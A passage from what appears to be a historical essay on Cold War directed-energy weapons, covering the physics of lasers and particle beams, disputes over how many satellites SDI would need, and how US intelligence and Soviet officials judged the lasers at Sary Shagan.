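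The group also calculated how many weapons a defence would need. A handful would be enough at an altitude of about 40,000 kilometres, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Mason (1979), in *Particle-beam weapons*, reported that in theory two could stop missiles fired from anywhere in the world. In low orbits, with a range of about 1,000 kilometres, the defence would need between 150 and 200. But destroying a missile from the high orbit is much harder, because the beam spreads as it travels. A beam that spreads by one microradian, a millionth of a radian, is a metre wide after 1,000 kilometres and 40 metres wide after 40,000. It then covers 1,600 times the area and needs 1,600 times as many particles to do the same damage.

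Parmentola and Tsipis brought the case to a wider public in *Particle-Beam Weapons* (Scientific American, 1979). They doubted that anyone could build such a weapon, and argued that countermeasures would make it ineffective anyway. The second argument would have applied even if American scientists had underestimated Soviet accelerator builders, as Keegan's supporters were sure they had.

The Black Vault's *Vulnerability Assessment of Charged Particle Beam Weapons* (1979), a declassified US government report, likewise treated prospective Soviet charged beams as weapons for use inside the atmosphere and neutral beams as weapons for space. A charged beam with a range of 5 kilometres could in principle defend a ship or a missile silo. But it would cover only about 80 square kilometres of ground, so it could not have neutralised the American missile force in the way Aviation Week had warned.

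None of this ruled out the possibility that the building at Semipalatinsk was a beam laboratory. At RADLAC's best rate, 5 MeV per metre, a 1 GeV accelerator would be 200 metres long, short enough to fit in the building, which was about 213 metres long.

### How far a laser can burn

Magnetic fields do not bend light, but a laser beam spreads because light is a wave. The best possible mirror focuses it to a bright central spot with a diameter of

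2.44 × wavelength × range / mirror diameter

Suppose a hydrogen-fluoride laser in orbit produces 25 megawatts of infrared light at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres, and a 10-metre mirror aims it at a missile 3,000 kilometres away. The spot is about 2 metres wide (2.44 × 0.0000027 × 3,000,000 / 10), with an area of roughly 31,000 square centimetres. Delivering a kilojoule to each square centimetre takes 31 megajoules. About 84 per cent of the light, or 21 megawatts, falls inside the spot, so the laser needs roughly 1.5 seconds to deliver that energy.

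This assumes perfect optics and pointing. An aiming error of one microradian would move the spot 3 metres, enough to miss most of the missile.

It also assumes that a kilojoule per square centimetre is enough. *Laser Weapons* (Anderberg and Wolbarsht, 1992) estimates that 0.7 kilojoules will pierce an aircraft's metal skin, but that reliably disabling the aircraft takes 5 to 10. Missile builders can also harden their boosters. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984) cites a Pentagon study team under James Fletcher, which estimated that a hardened booster could withstand 20 kilojoules per square centimetre, roughly enough to evaporate 3 millimetres of carbon. The paper calculates that the 25-megawatt laser would need seven seconds to destroy such a booster.

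The seven-second figure is for the centre of the spot, while the 1.5-second figure is an average over the whole spot. The light at the centre is more than four times as intense as the average. It delivers about 3 kilojoules per square centimetre every second, and so reaches 20 in just under seven seconds. At the average intensity, 20 times the energy would take 20 times as long, or about 30 seconds. A laser that only has to burn a small hole can use the bright centre if it holds the centre on one patch of the missile, which travels tens of kilometres in that time.

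Doubling the range makes the spot four times as large. From a satellite 39,000 kilometres away, high above the equator, the 1.5-second job would take about four minutes, which is longer than the MX's engines burn. Laser designers therefore had to choose low orbits, where most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

### The physicists' study of 1987

By the mid-1980s, physicists disagreed so widely about beam weapons that the American Physical Society set up a study group, which included members from the Air Force and the weapons laboratories. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had estimated that missile defence from space required lasers at least a million times brighter than any yet demonstrated on the ground. Douglas Tanimoto, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research on directed energy, objected that critics ignored great improvements in pointing. Physics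 Today reported that the programme's defenders also complained more broadly that critics' figures were often too conservative by factors of ten or more.

*Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) reported that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence.

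| Candidate | Achieved by 1987 | Needed for missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen- or deuterium-fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times as much power |
| Iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times as much power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet, pulsed) | 10 kilojoules a pulse | 100 megajoules a pulse |
| Free-electron laser | 1 megawatt at its peak, in near-infrared light | 1,000 megawatts on average |
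| Neutral particle beam | The right energy, at about a hundredth of the current | Both together, in a narrow beam |
| Electron beam guided by a laser | 95 metres | Up to 1,000 kilometres or more |

The fluoride lasers were closest to the goal, but a 200-kilowatt laser with the perfect 10-metre mirror of the earlier example would take three minutes to do what the 25-megawatt laser does in 1.5 seconds. In a mass launch, it could attack only one missile before the MX-type boosters burned out.

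Besides larger lasers, a ground-based weapon needed a way to correct for turbulent air, and clear skies. Engineers correct for turbulence by continuously bending a mirror to cancel the distortion. They had done this at low power with fewer than 100 adjustable points, but a weapon needed more than 10,000. Clouds block the beam altogether. The group estimated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one was clear, and seven sites 99.97 per cent. Both figures imply that cloud would close each site almost a third of the time.

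The group found too little information to decide whether engineers could close the gaps. It did not call the weapons impossible, since a hundredfold gap does not rule a weapon out. It estimated that an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research, even in the best of circumstances. The improvements also had to work together, since a more powerful laser is of little use if it ruins its own mirror or spoils its own beam.

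This verdict was much more cautious than "it will not work", but it was enough to discredit forecasts that beam weapons would arrive soon. Some of Keegan's sympathisers had expected an operational Soviet beam weapon by 1980. In 1987, American physicists who knew the field well still could not say whether one was achievable. Anderberg and Wolbarsht wrote in 1992 that nobody had yet fielded a high-energy laser weapon on the ground or in space, despite the money SDI had spent.

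### How many satellites?

In March 1984, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Space-Based Missile Defense* put the number of chemical-laser stations needed "in the thousands", even if every part worked perfectly and the Soviet Union did nothing in response. The Union was an advocacy group, but Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, and Garwin helped write the report, and both had advised the government on weapons for decades.

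Robert Jastrow, a physicist and founder of a NASA research institute, attacked the figure that December in Commentary magazine. The Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a folder of White House papers, contains his article and the replies to it. Jastrow had checked the calculation at home by turning a sheet of celluloid over a map of the northern hemisphere, and found that about 200 satellites would cover the Soviet missile fields. The Union had already corrected its number twice.

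| Estimate | Laser satellites | Assumption or method |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, March 1984 | 2,400 | All Soviet missiles in one place |
| The same, April 1984 | 800 | Missile fields spread over about 8,000 kilometres |
| The same, later in 1984 | 300 | Nearer missiles take less time to destroy |
| Carter, April 1984 | 160 | About one satellite in eleven within useful range |
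| Jastrow, December 1984 | About 200 | Four satellites in each of 50 orbits |
| Livermore, according to Jastrow | 90, or perhaps 45 | Computer studies, with lower orbits for the smaller figure |

Jastrow said that all the studies assumed much the same laser, of 20 or 25 megawatts with a mirror about 9 metres wide. The remaining differences therefore came from other assumptions. A rough formula, simpler than anything either side used, shows how sensitive the answer is to them:

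satellites = A × M × t / T

Here A is the number of satellites in orbit for each one within range, M is the number of missiles, t is the time needed to destroy one missile and T is the time available. Bethe and colleagues expected about six satellites to be out of range for each one in range, so A is 7. With 1,400 missiles, seven seconds to destroy each one and 100 seconds available, the formula gives 686 satellites.

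But the laser needs seven seconds only at its maximum range of 3,000 kilometres, and a quarter of that time at half the distance. If the average is 3 seconds, the number falls to 294. A Livermore study by C. T. Cunningham assumed boosters only half as hard as the Fletcher panel's and gave the defence 150 seconds. Putting those figures in the formula reduces the number to 98. The 3-second average is a guess, so the close match with the published numbers is partly luck. Still, reasonable changes to three inputs are enough to bring the Union's original estimate down to Livermore's order of magnitude.

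Bethe, Garwin and four co-authors admitted in their reply to Jastrow that the figure of 2,400 was an error, which they had publicly corrected within five weeks. They said there was no "right" number, because the number depended on unknown equipment and an unknown attack. They also objected that Jastrow treated the smallest estimate as the most accurate, even though a small fleet is easier to destroy.

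Jastrow's article also noted that the errors all made the defence look worse, and suggested that the Union's physicists had checked their arithmetic less carefully when it gave the answer they expected. This is plausible. At his price of a billion dollars a satellite, the error in the number of satellites raised the cost from $90 billion to $2.4 trillion. But the Union's assumptions favoured the defence. Its imaginary lasers never missed or broke down, and they were more than 100 times as powerful as any that the American Physical Society's group could find with an acceptable beam. The Livermore estimates depended on the same kind of laser, so the figure of 90 satellites was just as far from anything that engineers could build.

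The two sides also disagreed about how many more satellites the defense would need if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Jastrow, citing physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, said that the number of satellites need only grow with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require twice as many satellites. If the missiles are spread evenly over a vast area and the lasers are all at the same height, doubling the number of lasers halves the number of targets for each. It also brings each target closer, which halves the time needed to destroy it. The fleet can then handle four times as many missiles.

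Carter answered that the actual missiles were in a band across the Soviet Union and the lasers would be hundreds of kilometres above them. Adding satellites does not bring them much closer to a cluster of silos, so the number of satellites has to grow almost in proportion to the number of missiles. Jastrow calculated that the Soviet Union would need five times as many missiles to overwhelm a defence of 100 satellites that stopped 80 per cent of them. By his rule, the United States could respond with about 124 more satellites, but under direct proportionality it would need 400 more. Carter had the better argument for clustered missiles, and the Soviet Union was free to cluster its missiles.

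### Faster rockets, spin and balloons

All these estimates assumed that the attacker kept the same missiles. Bethe and colleagues thought the most effective change would be to make the engines burn faster. They described a hypothetical version of the MX whose engines burn for 50 seconds instead of about three minutes and shut off at an altitude of 90 kilometres. It would release all its warheads by 110 kilometres.

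For some weapons, this is worse than having less time. A neutral particle beam cannot reach below about 120 kilometres by Bloembergen and colleagues' estimate, or 160 by Carter's, so it never gets a shot at the booster or at the bus while it is releasing warheads. X-rays do not penetrate below about 80 kilometres, which leaves an X-ray laser the last few kilometres of the burn at best. An infrared laser can still fire, but it has to hurry. Bethe and his co-authors took Cunningham's figure of 120 satellites for missiles in one place and recalculated it for 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles, allowing 40 seconds instead of 150:

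120 × (3,000/1,400) × (150/40) = 964

At a billion dollars each, that is nearly $1 trillion of satellites against missiles that they expected to cost about $50 billion.

An aerospace company working for the Fletcher panel estimated that fast-burning engines would reduce a missile's payload by no more than 20 per cent. Jastrow objected that Soviet engineers could not attach new protection to fragile rockets without redesigning and retesting them. His objection was fair for existing missiles, but the defence was at least a decade away, which gave the Soviet Union time to design new ones.

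Spinning a missile is a weaker defence. A beam heats only the side facing it, and spin spreads the heat around the whole circumference, which is π times the diameter, so the laser needs up to about three times as long. Jastrow pointed out that a pulsed laser could recover this time by hitting the same spot on each turn, and a Commentary reader replied that the missile could vary its spin. A polished surface reflects some of the light, but dirt and heat soon dull it, so Bethe and colleagues proposed a peel-off foil to keep the surface clean during the climb.

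Decoys work best after the engines stop. Space has no air to slow light objects, so an empty balloon follows the same path as one with a warhead inside. Bethe and colleagues estimated that each bus could release 100 empty aluminised balloons weighing 100 grams each, along with warheads in identical balloons. If 1,400 missiles did this, the defence would face 140,000 empty balloons.

Jastrow suggested hitting each balloon with a laser pulse and watching how far it recoiled, since an empty one would move more. Another reader asked why a defence that could hit every balloon would not simply destroy them all. One answer is that testing a balloon takes less energy than destroying it. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that a particle beam could identify a heavy object in a tenth to a thousandth of the time needed to destroy it. However, testing 140,000 balloons in 25 minutes means testing 93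 every second. If each device could test ten a second, nine or ten devices would have to be within range throughout, and nobody had shown that a beam could switch targets that fast.

The attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A one-ounce pellet hitting a satellite head-on at 16 kilometres a second carries almost as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Bethe and colleagues calculated that it would go through 15 centimetres of steel, and a laser's main mirror is far more delicate than steel.

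Westwick records that Soviet scientists quickly identified fast-burning boosters, spinning missiles and decoys as answers to SDI. The Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, told Congress that an attacker could overcome any defence with more missiles and "decoys, decoys, decoys, decoys". Most of these countermeasures had not been built either, and some would probably have worked less well than their inventors expected. But the American Sprint interceptor had already shown in the 1970s that a rocket could burn very fast, while no one had a laser with even a hundredth of the power required.

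### The design nobody has thought of

Both formulas apply to every country's weapons. No secret programme could stop the Earth's magnetic field from bending a charged beam, or focus light more tightly than its wavelength and mirror allowed. An outsider is more likely to make a mistake in choosing which design to apply the formulas to.

The Union of Concerned Scientists made such a mistake with neutral beams. A wide beam spreads less, so the Union's physicists assumed a wide accelerator and concluded that it would weigh 40,000 tons. Colleagues then pointed out that a small accelerator could produce a narrow beam, which magnets could widen. Jastrow put the corrected weight at 25 tons. The Union replied that this left out the magnets, which were much heavier than the accelerator, but it withdrew its original figure.

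The bending of charged beams, given by r = p/(qB), did not rule out every long-range electron beam in principle. If a laser first ionizes a path through very thin air, the charged gas can hold an electron beam on course against the Earth's magnetic field. Bloembergen and colleagues reported that this had worked in a laboratory over 95 metres. A weapon with a range of 1,000 kilometres would need to extend that distance more than ten thousandfold, and the method would fail where the air was too thick or too thin.

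More than 130 specialists met at the Air Force Academy in January 1980 to list the open questions about particle beams. Their survey, *Particle Beam Research Issues*, acknowledged that they could not anticipate opportunities from future research, some perhaps unrelated to weapons. A calculation can show that a particular design fails or needs a hundred times more power than anyone has produced, but it cannot rule out that a rival's physicists have found a better design.

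Soviet physicists had found better components for neutral beams. By 1983 the American programme at Los Alamos was building its accelerator around a radiofrequency quadrupole, a compact device that focuses and speeds up a beam. According to Physics Today, the Los Alamos team had taken the concepts for both the quadrupole and the particle source from published Soviet papers.

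## How Washington judged Soviet lasers

Soviet physicists spent much of the 1970s trying to build a laser that could destroy nuclear warheads. Keegan had misjudged the purpose of the work at Semipalatinsk, but the American analysts who studied the laser programme were right about its purpose and disagreed about how far it had progressed. Most of the argument concerned Sary Shagan, a range on the western shore of Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its air and missile defences.

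### "Pretty well vindicates George"

In July 1980, Aviation Week & Space Technology published "Soviets Build Directed-Energy Weapon". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet progress reported on satellite killer devices* (1980), the magazine said that the Soviet Union was building a particle-beam device to destroy satellites and might already have an operational laser that could damage American spacecraft in low orbit.

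The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly used the magazine's reporting in a column that year. She quoted a senior Defense Department official as saying that new intelligence about Sary Shagan "pretty well vindicates George [Keegan]" and that he was "about 90% correct". Schlafly added that it did not matter whether the weapon was a laser or a particle beam, since both used a huge amount of energy.

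Keegan had claimed to identify a charged-particle beam in one building near Semipalatinsk. The best evidence at Sary Shagan, several hundred kilometres away, was for a laser, which depends on different physics. A laser programme there supported Keegan's broader belief that Soviet leaders wanted beam weapons and would fund them, but it was not evidence about the building near Semipalatinsk.

### The Estimate of October 1982

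Five months before Reagan's speech on missile defence, the intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), for the president's national security adviser. Its chapter on directed energy was much more cautious than the magazine. The agencies believed the Soviet Union had a programme to develop lasers against missiles, but were unsure of its full scope, its status and how the weapon would work. They had only "limited indications" of research into whether particle-beam weapons were feasible. They doubted that Soviet engineers could build one yet or were close to solving the technical problems.

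| Soviet weapon against missiles | Prototype | In service | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based laser | Tests from the early 1990s | Probably after 2000 | DIA and Army: early to mid-1990s |
| Space-based laser | After 1990 | After 2000 | None |
| Ground-based particle beam | At least 10 to 15 years away | No date | None |
| Space-based particle beam | Unlikely before 2000 | No date | DIA: a weaker version, to disrupt electronics, in the 1990s |

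The DIA and Army intelligence expected a Soviet ground-based laser to enter service at least five years earlier than the other agencies did, because they disagreed about whether the Soviets would need a prototype. All the agencies expected Soviet engineers to use a large laser at the test range during the 1980s to find out whether the idea worked. Most thought that if it did, the engineers would still have to design and build a prototype weapon. The DIA and the Army thought the engineers could skip this step if the test laser hit warheads.

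Analysts in Washington admitted that they did not know how a ground-based laser would cope with the heavy cloud over many of the places that Soviet commanders would want to protect. This gave them little reassurance, because they thought the Soviet Union might deploy a weapon that worked only in some conditions. They wrote that they had difficulty assigning probabilities to rival readings of the evidence on missile defence in general, but that a Soviet defence would have such serious consequences that "even a low probability" of one was cause for concern.

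### A second estimate, and dates that kept moving

In a Top Secret 1985 estimate of Soviet space programmes, the CIA and the other agencies now judged that two sites at Sary Shagan had high-energy lasers with the "potential" to attack satellites from the ground.

Their figures show how little they knew about what was inside. For one site, they considered several "candidate devices", lasers that the building might contain. Depending on their assumptions, the laser could do structural damage to an unprotected satellite at a maximum altitude of between 100 and 400 kilometres, and could damage delicate components at up to 500 kilometres, or perhaps 3,000. The analysts also thought that Soviet engineers were probably developing a 2-megawatt carbon dioxide laser.

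Between 1982 and 1985, the agencies pushed back some of their forecasts. In both years, they put a long-range, ground-based particle beam at least 10 to 15 years away. In 1982 they expected a prototype space-based laser for missile defence some time after 1990, but by 1985 they expected it in the mid-1990s at the earliest. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau pointed out in a dissent that the agencies had for years predicted tests of space-based lasers much sooner than later events justified.

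The same bureau and Army intelligence also disagreed with the majority about two unfinished installations. The majority thought that a mountaintop site near Dushanbe, close to Afghanistan, was most likely a directed-energy weapon, and that a larger complex at Storozhevaya, north of the Caucasus, might include one. The dissenters said there was too little evidence to judge what either site was for. They were probably right to be cautious about Storozhevaya. The majority had listed space tracking as a possible purpose, and Soviet officials wrote in 1987 of a space-surveillance system called Krona under construction near Zelenchuk, in the same region.

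### What officials told the public

The Pentagon published a glossy booklet called *Soviet Military Power* almost every year. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes it as propaganda meant to help win votes in Congress for military spending. The April 1985 edition credited the Soviet Union with "two ground-based lasers that are capable of attacking satellites in various orbits". According to the secret estimate of the same year, the lasers had only the potential to do this, and the figures for their range depended on guesses about which devices they were. A drawing in the booklet showed a domed building at Sary Shagan firing a bright beam into the sky.

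The Defense and State Departments reused the scene that October in a pamphlet about Soviet defences and wrote in the caption that the lasers could attack satellites "today". In a note at the front, they warned that the illustrations were "not precise in every detail" but "as authentic as possible".

The CIA also circulated a paper on Soviet beam weapons in March 1985. *CIA*, a Washington Times article by Gertz (1985), quoted the paper's conclusion that the Soviet Union could have prototype lasers for use against satellites and ballistic missiles "in the late 1980s". The 1982 Estimate had put the missile-defence prototypes in the 1990s. The secret estimate of 1985 gave the late 1980s as the earliest date for a first test of a large space-based laser against satellites and the early 1990s as the more likely date, but the newspaper article gave only the earlier one.

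In April 1986 the CIA and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics held a conference on Soviet "threat technology" at CIA headquarters. The assessments prepared for it kept most of the qualifications. According to them, the Soviet laser effort would cost about $1 billion a year "if carried out in the United States", and there was a low probability that the Soviet Union would test a space-based particle beam before 2000.

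Some officials thought the public was hearing too little about Soviet defences. That October, Lawrence Gershwin, the senior intelligence officer for strategic weapons, told the CIA's director and deputy director that the campaign to publicise those defences was "a general failure" (Gershwin, 1986, *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*). He thought the published material was good, but wrote that the Pentagon lacked the necessary credibility. One option was for him and the deputy director, Robert Gates, to give Congress an unclassified briefing. Gershwin warned that critics might then accuse them, unfairly in his view, of politicising intelligence by releasing it selectively.

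Six weeks later, Gates gave a public speech in San Francisco, Gates (1986), *The Soviets and SDI*. In January 1987, he repeated its claims about lasers to military intelligence professionals in Gates (1987), *The Soviets and SDI*. He wanted to show that the Soviet Union had its own version of SDI and that the United States needed a defence too.

| Subject | Classified assessment | Public claim |
|---|---|---|
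| Lasers at Sary Shagan | "Potential" to attack satellites | *Soviet Military Power*: "capable of attacking satellites" |
| Staff | About 10,000 in all laser work, some of it relevant to weapons | Gates: 10,000 working on lasers for weapons |
| Cost | $1 billion a year if the United States did the same work | Gates: roughly $1 billion a year |
| Space-based laser against satellites | 40 to 60 per cent chance of a prototype test in the early 1990s, with dissents | Gates: a prototype possible by the early 1990s |
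| Space-based particle beam | Low probability of a test before 2000 | Gates: may test one against satellite electronics in the 1990s |
| Ground-based laser against missiles | In service after 2000 | Gates: the same |

Gates did not move up the expected date for a laser that could stop missiles, the weapon that mattered most. He said only that the lasers at Sary Shagan could "interfere with" American satellites, a weaker claim than the Pentagon's. He also told both audiences that estimates of Soviet military spending were not particularly reliable in absolute terms.

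The figure of 10,000 people, however, was wrong as Gates gave it. Analysts had used published scientific papers to estimate how many people worked on lasers of every kind, including laser radars and other civilian and military equipment. Gates counted them all as working on weapons. His $1 billion figure was similarly misleading because he left out its condition. Analysts had calculated what Soviet staff and buildings would have cost at American prices, which is a reasonable way to compare the size of two programmes but does not measure what Moscow spent.

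In 1985, the State Department and Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, dissented on space-based lasers, judging that Soviet engineers probably would not complete successful tests in low orbit by the early 1990s. Gates later told an audience in San Francisco that the Soviet Union "could" have a prototype by then. This did not contradict the dissent, but he did not say how likely a prototype was, so his audience had no way of knowing that his own office had thought it improbable.

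### What the Soviet engineers had

Terra-3, the main Soviet effort to build a laser for missile defence, was over when the agencies wrote their 1982 Estimate. According to Podvig, the government ended it in 1978, after the engineers failed to show that their lasers could intercept warheads.

Other laser projects continued, including an airborne laser called Dreif. According to Podvig, engineers tested it on an Ilyushin-76 transport plane, and it reportedly produced about 1 megawatt. Gordon (1986), in *U.S. Aides Report Soviet Lost Airborne Laser Lab in a Fire*, put the American counterpart at 400 kilowatts, less than half as powerful, and reported that the Air Force had cancelled the project because of its cost and doubts about its military use. American officials told Gordon that a fire had destroyed a Soviet flying laser laboratory on the ground near Moscow that spring or summer. They were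 right to take Soviet work on airborne lasers seriously, but a megawatt laser in an aeroplane could not stop a missile attack. *Soviet Military Power* itself suggested using airborne lasers mainly against cruise missiles and to protect other aircraft.

Three senior officials listed the lasers at Sary Shagan in *About the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (CPSU Central Committee, 1987), a secret paper for the Communist Party leadership. The first, Terra-3K, was left over from the old programme and consisted of a telescope and a laser of up to 5 kilowatts. Engineers used it to practise aiming an anti-satellite weapon. The second, LE-1, used ruby lasers to measure the distance to spacecraft up to 500 kilometres away. The third, Omega-2M, was a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts for use against aircraft. Engineers also planned to build an experimental part of a new anti-satellite system, Gamma,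 at Sary Shagan by 1991.

The Soviet Union had a laser at Sary Shagan powerful enough to alarm the Pentagon, but its purpose was air defence. The laser that engineers used to practise aiming at satellites was about 140 times weaker.

### Three hours at Sary Shagan

In February 1987 Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, asked the party leadership to let foreign scientists and journalists see the buildings in the Pentagon's drawing, but the leadership refused. On 8 July 1989 he took ten Americans there on a trip organised with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The visitors included three members of Congress, two newspaper reporters and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist.

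Von Hippel's account appeared that November alongside an article by Velikhov, *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. Von Hippel had expected something like the US 2-megawatt chemical laser at White Sands, New Mexico, but the group found no high-powered laser. The Soviet side had confirmed the visit too late for an American laser specialist to come, and the visitors had only about three hours. They took more than 100 photographs, which US intelligence experts used to confirm that this was the building in the drawing.

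*Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes what the group saw and what the staff told them. One building held a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser. Its light travelled through an underground tunnel to the main building, where only 1 to 2 kilowatts reached the beam director, the pair of movable mirrors that aimed it at the sky. The main building also held 19 ruby lasers averaging 5 watts each, or 95 watts in all. The computer took its instructions from punched cards.

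The staff said they used the lasers a few times a week to track aircraft up to 60 or 70 kilometres away. The aircraft carried reflectors that sent the light straight back. The staff had also tried to track a satellite carrying such a reflector, most recently in August 1988, but had never managed to follow it continuously.

About a kilometre away, the visitors entered an unfinished underground hall some 70 metres long, 30 wide and 10 high, with heavy blast doors. The staff said it was built around 1970 for a high-powered laser. One idea was to power the laser with bursts of electricity from chemical explosions outside, with a thick wall above ground to shield the roof. The engineers abandoned the project early. An American analyst could reasonably have concluded from satellite photographs that a very large laser was planned there, but could not have seen that the hall was empty.

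The equipment on show could not have handled a much stronger beam. The carbon dioxide laser's beam bounced off an uncooled, gold-plated mirror 30 centimetres wide. Gold reflects about 99 per cent of such light, so a 1-megawatt beam would have left 10 kilowatts of heat in the mirror, about as much as three or four electric kettles produce. Dust from the open air could also settle on the mirror and burn through the gold.

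The complex's power supply is also evidence against a 2-megawatt laser there. The 20-kilowatt laser consumed about 400 kilowatts, so a 2-megawatt laser of the same type and efficiency would need about 40 megawatts, but the whole complex had only 5 megawatts. This argument does not apply to chemical lasers, which get their energy from fuel.

### Could it have harmed a satellite?

The formula for the size of a laser's spot gives a rough answer. For light with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, leaving a 0.3-metre opening and reaching a satellite 400 kilometres overhead, the spot is

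2.44 × 0.0000106 × 400,000 / 0.3 = 34 metres

across. A 2-kilowatt beam spread over that area delivers about 2 watts per square metre. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360, so the laser is hundreds of times weaker. Even at the bright centre of the spot, it is more than 150 times weaker, and turbulence in the air would weaken it further. No satellite built to survive sunlight would notice the extra heat.

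If a 2-megawatt laser had filled the beam director's one-metre opening, its spot at 400 kilometres would have been about 10 metres across, with an average intensity of 20,000 watts per square metre. This is about 15 times as strong as sunlight, and might well overheat an unprotected satellite if the laser stayed on target. The Pentagon's fear was reasonable for the laser it imagined, but the actual laser produced a beam about 10,000 times less intense at the satellite.

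Sunlight is a poor comparison for judging the laser's effect on a sensor, however. An infrared sensor detects only a narrow band of wavelengths, and its telescope concentrates the light from each direction onto a small detector. Suppose that each detector covers a patch of ground 40 metres across, through a filter that passes a band 1 micrometre wide centred on the laser's wavelength. The natural glow of that patch delivers less than a ten-millionth of a watt per square metre at the satellite. The laser would be more than 20 million times brighter, which could dazzle the detector and might damage it.

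To interfere with a satellite at 10.6 micrometres, the laser would need a sensor that was looking towards Sary Shagan and was sensitive to light near that wavelength, which ordinary glass lenses block. The ruby lasers were weaker, but their red light is closer to what ordinary cameras detect. With either type, the operators would have to keep the beam on the satellite, which they had failed to do even when the satellite carried a reflector to help them. The visit therefore ruled out a weapon that could burn satellites, but not occasional interference with a suitable sensor. Gates's phrase "interfere with" might be defensible on this reading, but "capable of attacking satellites in various orbits" is much harder to defend.

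### The Pentagon's answer and a later objection

Four days after the visit, the Pentagon rejected the group's conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* quoted its spokesman, Rick Oborn, saying that the visitors' videotape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years now". He maintained that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, but the visitors said that would take a laser 1,000 times more powerful. The Pentagon had a reason to defend its claim, because it was using Soviet anti-satellite weapons to justify a request for $94.5 million for similar American work, though this does not make the claim false.

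Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, made a better argument when he told the newspaper that the group had seen a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort and could not call the whole site harmless. After the visitors returned, CIA analysts told them that there might be another laser installation at Sary Shagan, a "facility B". The Soviet list of 1987 supports the analysts' suspicion, since it includes Omega-2M, which the visitors never saw.

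James Benford, a microwave physicist, raised a further objection in a letter to Physics Today, Benford (2014), *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*. He argued that two years had passed between Velikhov's proposal and the visit, so the Soviet authorities could have removed anything they did not want the Americans to see. He also cited Polyus, a spacecraft launched in May 1987 that he described as a 1-megawatt laser, as proof that Soviet lasers were far ahead of American ones. Polyus never reached orbit, so the launch provided no evidence of how such a laser would perform in space.

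Soviet papers from February 1987 make it unlikely that equipment was removed before the visit, though that is a fair concern about any inspection the host arranges. Officials wrote the papers in secret for their own leaders, before anyone had a chance to clear the buildings, and described the same kind of equipment that the visitors later saw. The CPSU Central Committee staff note *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* said that LE-1 looked "like a museum item", and one of the American visitors later called the computer a "museum piece".

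The accounts differ in some details. The paper for the leadership listed 49 ruby beams for LE-1, while the visitors counted 19 lasers. It also listed 5 kilowatts for Terra-3K, while the staff reported 20 in 1989. The power figures may differ because they were measured at different points, since so much of the light was lost in the tunnel. Neither discrepancy is large enough to allow for a megawatt laser. Benford was right that the visit did not reveal the full Soviet programme, but probably wrong to suspect that the building had once held something much more powerful.

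### Denials that were partly true

Velikhov's February 1987 proposal to the leadership, *Reference note*, summarised the Soviet Union's public account of the complex. Colonel General Nikolai Chervov had said at a press conference in Geneva, and on other occasions, that it only tracked satellites and had thousands of times less power than it would need to destroy one. He was roughly right about the power but wrong about the purpose. According to the staff note, a specialist would see at once that Terra-3K was a simulator for adjusting weapons, not a measuring device. In 1989 the staff at Sary Shagan still told the visitors that the installation was for research on laser radar.

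Velikhov's 1989 article was also misleading. It said that the government had stopped its work on directed-energy weapons around the time of the ABM Treaty in 1972. But by Podvig's account Terra-3 continued for another six years, and the Skif project for a laser in space began in 1976. The CIA had been right to call Velikhov a central figure in beam-weapons research, since he described himself to the leadership as the scientific director of the work at Sary Shagan. Gates cited Velikhov's role to mock a newspaper advertisement in which he and some 200 other Soviet scientists declared that SDI would not work. But people who had worked on such weapons for years without success were well placed to judge how difficult they were to build.

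American officials also had good reason to distrust Soviet denials about lasers, because Moscow had lied about a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. Gates called this "preposterous" and said the radar violated the ABM Treaty. Hoffman found that a Soviet defence adviser privately conceded the violation in December 1986, a month after Gates's first speech, but the government did not admit it publicly until 1989.

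Velikhov thought that opening Sary Shagan would expose an American falsehood. He noted that the British foreign secretary had cited the laser site as a reason to support Britain's part in SDI. The staff note objected that visitors would pass other secret equipment on the way, and that such old lasers would make the Soviet Union look either backward or insincere. Its "key point" was that it was "absolutely unclear why we have to prove our lack of means" to undermine SDI. The staff preferred to let the Americans go on believing in a laser that did not exist. But the three officials who advised the leadership to refuse the visit had acknowledged in their own paper that American military and industrial circles were using the claims about Sary Shagan to speed up SDI.

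## How Moscow judged the Strategic Defense Initiative

Evgeny Velikhov, the scientific director of the laser work at Sary Shagan, also led one of the first Soviet assessments of SDI. Shortly after Reagan's March 1983 speech, the Military-Industrial Commission put him in charge of a group of scientists, officers and defence-industry officials assigned to evaluate directed-energy weapons. According to Podvig, they concluded that no one was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

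Soviet leaders still spent years trying to stop SDI and made it a central issue at the 1985 and 1986 summits. Westwick quotes Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet institute for space science: "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

### What the experts concluded and what Gorbachev heard

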